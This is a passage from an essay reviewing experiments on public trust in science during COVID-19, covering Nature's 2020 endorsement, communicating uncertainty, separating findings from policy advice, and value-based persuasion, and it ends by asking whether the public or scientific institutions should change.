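None of this made people better judges of models. A well-informed reader in the summer of 2020 would have trusted the University of Washington's forecast less after it failed, but would not have trusted the Imperial College projection less because of that failure, since the projection was for a case in which nobody acted. The alarming message would have raised support for a bad model as easily as for a good one.

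### *Nature* endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, citing Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affected people's trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang had half of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table gives the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

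| Belief | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

Zhang then offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Participants could choose articles from the Mayo Clinic or news websites instead, so they could turn down *Nature*'s and still get the information. The endorsement did not detectably change participants' opinions of either candidate.

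Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning about the journal, rather than just reacting to a reminder of politics. Anger at the mention of Biden would not easily explain the difference either.

An endorsement is fair evidence of the political preferences of a journal's editors, but much weaker evidence about their knowledge of vaccines. Yet trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell further than trust in its impartiality. One reason may be that Trump supporters already doubted its impartiality, so trust in it had less room to fall. Another may be that the editors had praised Biden's likely handling of the pandemic, which a Trump supporter could sincerely consider a scientific misjudgment. Either way, fewer people wanted to read the vaccine article, even though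 it was no less accurate than before.

The experiment measured the effect of a single exposure, and Zhang could not tell how long the effect lasted or how many Americans had noticed the real endorsement. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes separate research with a similar result, in which trust fell most among conservatives. Scientists may lose less trust by advocating a policy than by backing a candidate. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility.

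### Admitting uncertainty

Officials often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make people doubt them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns report in their review, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, that vague words reduced trust in the figures and their source, while a numerical range did not. They also found that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing, as it did over the Santa Clara survey.

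Admitting uncertainty may raise or lower trust, depending on what people already believe. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on COVID-19 vaccines with 600 people and one on extreme weather with 1,001. Participants read evidence that either fitted or contradicted their beliefs, with or without a statement of its uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fitted a person's beliefs and raised it when the evidence contradicted them.

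A scientist who admits doubt about a welcome finding may therefore disappoint her supporters and win some respect from her opponents. This conflicts with earlier experiments by van der Bles and her colleagues, in which prior beliefs did not alter people's response to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues also found that the effect on trust seemed separate from any effect on people's later beliefs, so someone could trust a candid scientist more and still not accept her finding.

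Stedtnitz and her colleagues tested how people respond when results turn out worse than first estimated. On December 22, 2020, they asked 2,165 British adults to imagine being offered a new vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or its risk of serious side effects. Others saw the same estimate with a range around it, and some of them also read why an exact figure was impossible. Later in the survey, everyone in these groups learned the results from a few months of use, which were at the bad end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects was first estimated at 2 per 10,000 people and later reported as 6 per 10,000.

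At first, seeing the range did not reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated. Its only negative effect was that people who had also read the explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had seen only the single estimate. The result for side effects was similar but could have been due to chance. People who had seen the range were also more likely to say the vaccine had performed as expected.

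Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing calibration. A result inside the announced range is no reason to think the forecaster incompetent, and people did not treat it as one. Those who had seen only a single figure had more reason to be annoyed, because the manufacturer had implied that its forecast was more precise than it was. A result outside the range should have lowered trust in the forecaster, but the researchers never showed people one. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether people were checking the forecast against the result or merely found ranges reassuring.

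*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomized trial that also used announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, similarly found that a confident announcement had some initial benefits but could do damage later if the confidence was not justified. The first official advice on masks was given with unjustified confidence.

### Separating findings from advice

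Some theorists think people would trust scientists on the other side of a dispute more if the scientists kept their findings separate from their policy views. Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, tested this in Germany with disputes over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves near homes. An honest broker explains the evidence and leaves the decision to others, while an epistocrat thinks those who know most should decide. Post and Bienzeisler present separating findings from policy views as a way to reduce distrust, though not eliminate it.

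The separation could also improve judgment. If the epidemiologist in the earlier example gives the father a probability instead of a verdict, he can reject her advice about the school without doubting her science. But higher trust would not prove that judgment had improved, because neither being an honest broker nor having strong political views determines whether a scientist is right about the facts.

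### Appeals to values, parenthood and personal reasons

If conservatives distrust scientists because they think scientists oppose their values, a message that fits those values might help. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, tested five such strategies on 7,800 Americans. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had any results. None of the brief messages raised conservatives' trust, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*.

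That failure contrasts with the experiment by Rothwell and colleagues, in which one statement from pediatricians raised support for in-person schooling by 15 points. It seems easier to change people's minds about schools than about scientists. This may be good news for public health, because people can accept a particular finding without first changing their opinion of scientists in general.

Another approach is to make people think of themselves as something other than Republicans or Democrats. Zeng (2021), in *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization*, recruited 237 American parents in August 2020. Half answered questions about their relationship with their children, and the other half listed what they had recently eaten and drunk. All then read the same basic facts about COVID-19. Among Republicans, those who had thought about their children rated the risk of the virus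 at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.31 for the others, and were more willing to keep their distance from people. The questions about children made no detectable difference among Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed.

The evidence is weak because only 96 of the parents were Republicans and some of the reported statistics are inconsistent. In the results on support for restrictions, Zeng reports a test statistic of −0.80 and a p-value of 0.03, which cannot both be right for a sample of that size.

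Even a solid result would not show that people reasoned better. Thinking about a child tells people nothing about a virus, and this virus posed very little risk to children. The reminder in Zeng's study may have replaced a political motive with a parental one, which happened to favor caution. In an argument about reopening schools, the same reminder could have pushed some parents the other way.

In *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu looked for motivated reasoning by challenging people's most important political positions, since people may not bother to defend opinions they hold weakly. They asked participants to name these positions and used GPT-3, an early AI language model, to write a counterargument for each person. Velez recounts in *The Fairest Test* that civil counterarguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones made their views more extreme.

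The finding about tone suggests that calling opponents of lockdown anti-science was a poor way to persuade them. Tailoring arguments to each person may add little, since Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that customized messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. Velez and Liu wrote counterarguments to whatever people believed. A civil argument may make people less certain of true beliefs as well as false ones, so lower certainty does not show better judgment.

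### Correct the public or the institutions?

The case for trying to change the public's attitudes starts with the harm done by misplaced suspicion, such as the extra deaths among Republicans in Florida and Ohio once every adult could get a vaccine. The vaccine trials were already worth believing without any reform by scientists, but people needed to hear about them from someone they trusted. In the Harvard poll, 89% of Americans trusted health recommendations from nurses, 88% from doctors and 70% from their local health department, so Paul may believe his own doctor even if he won't believe a research team.

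This approach depends on the persuaders being right. A successful campaign for trust in the CDC in late August 2020 would have spread bad testing advice that officials had posted over the objections of the agency's scientists. "Trust the CDC" would also have meant following one childhood vaccine schedule in 2023 and a different one in 2026, and it could have been good advice both times only if the evidence had changed.

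Some would start with scientific institutions, arguing that they should earn the public's trust. In one survey, 84% of Britons trusted science at least to some degree, but about three in ten thought it had become too closely associated with political causes. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, concluded from the survey that the main task was for scientists to reflect on themselves rather than to persuade the public. *Enhancing Trust in Science* (Chan, 2025) lists partisanship and doubts about integrity or transparency among the things that can quickly destroy trust, along with political suppression of scientists and misinformation in the media.

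Zhang's experiment is the best evidence for this side, since *Nature*'s endorsement reduced trust in the journal and persuaded nobody. The journal's editors could reply that a president's treatment of science is their business, and that an endorsement can be right even if it changes no votes. This is a reasonable view of their duty, but they also have to consider the readers who turned down an accurate article on vaccines after seeing the endorsement.

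Restraint may prevent a loss of trust without reversing one. In October 2025, when Bhattacharya had been running the NIH for six months, Pew found that Republicans' confidence in scientists was no higher than a year earlier. This is only a rough test of reform, because appointing a critic of lockdowns doesn't in itself make research more reliable. But it suggests that people who lost confidence in 2020 and 2021 will not regain it just because the leadership has changed.

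Institutions also control most of the information a careful reader needs to tell good findings from bad. Most pandemic preprints came without data or code to check, and officials often stated conclusions without giving the probabilities behind them. A bar owner in 2020 who wanted to know whether a frightening forecast was sound could learn little from a headline number and an instruction to follow the science.
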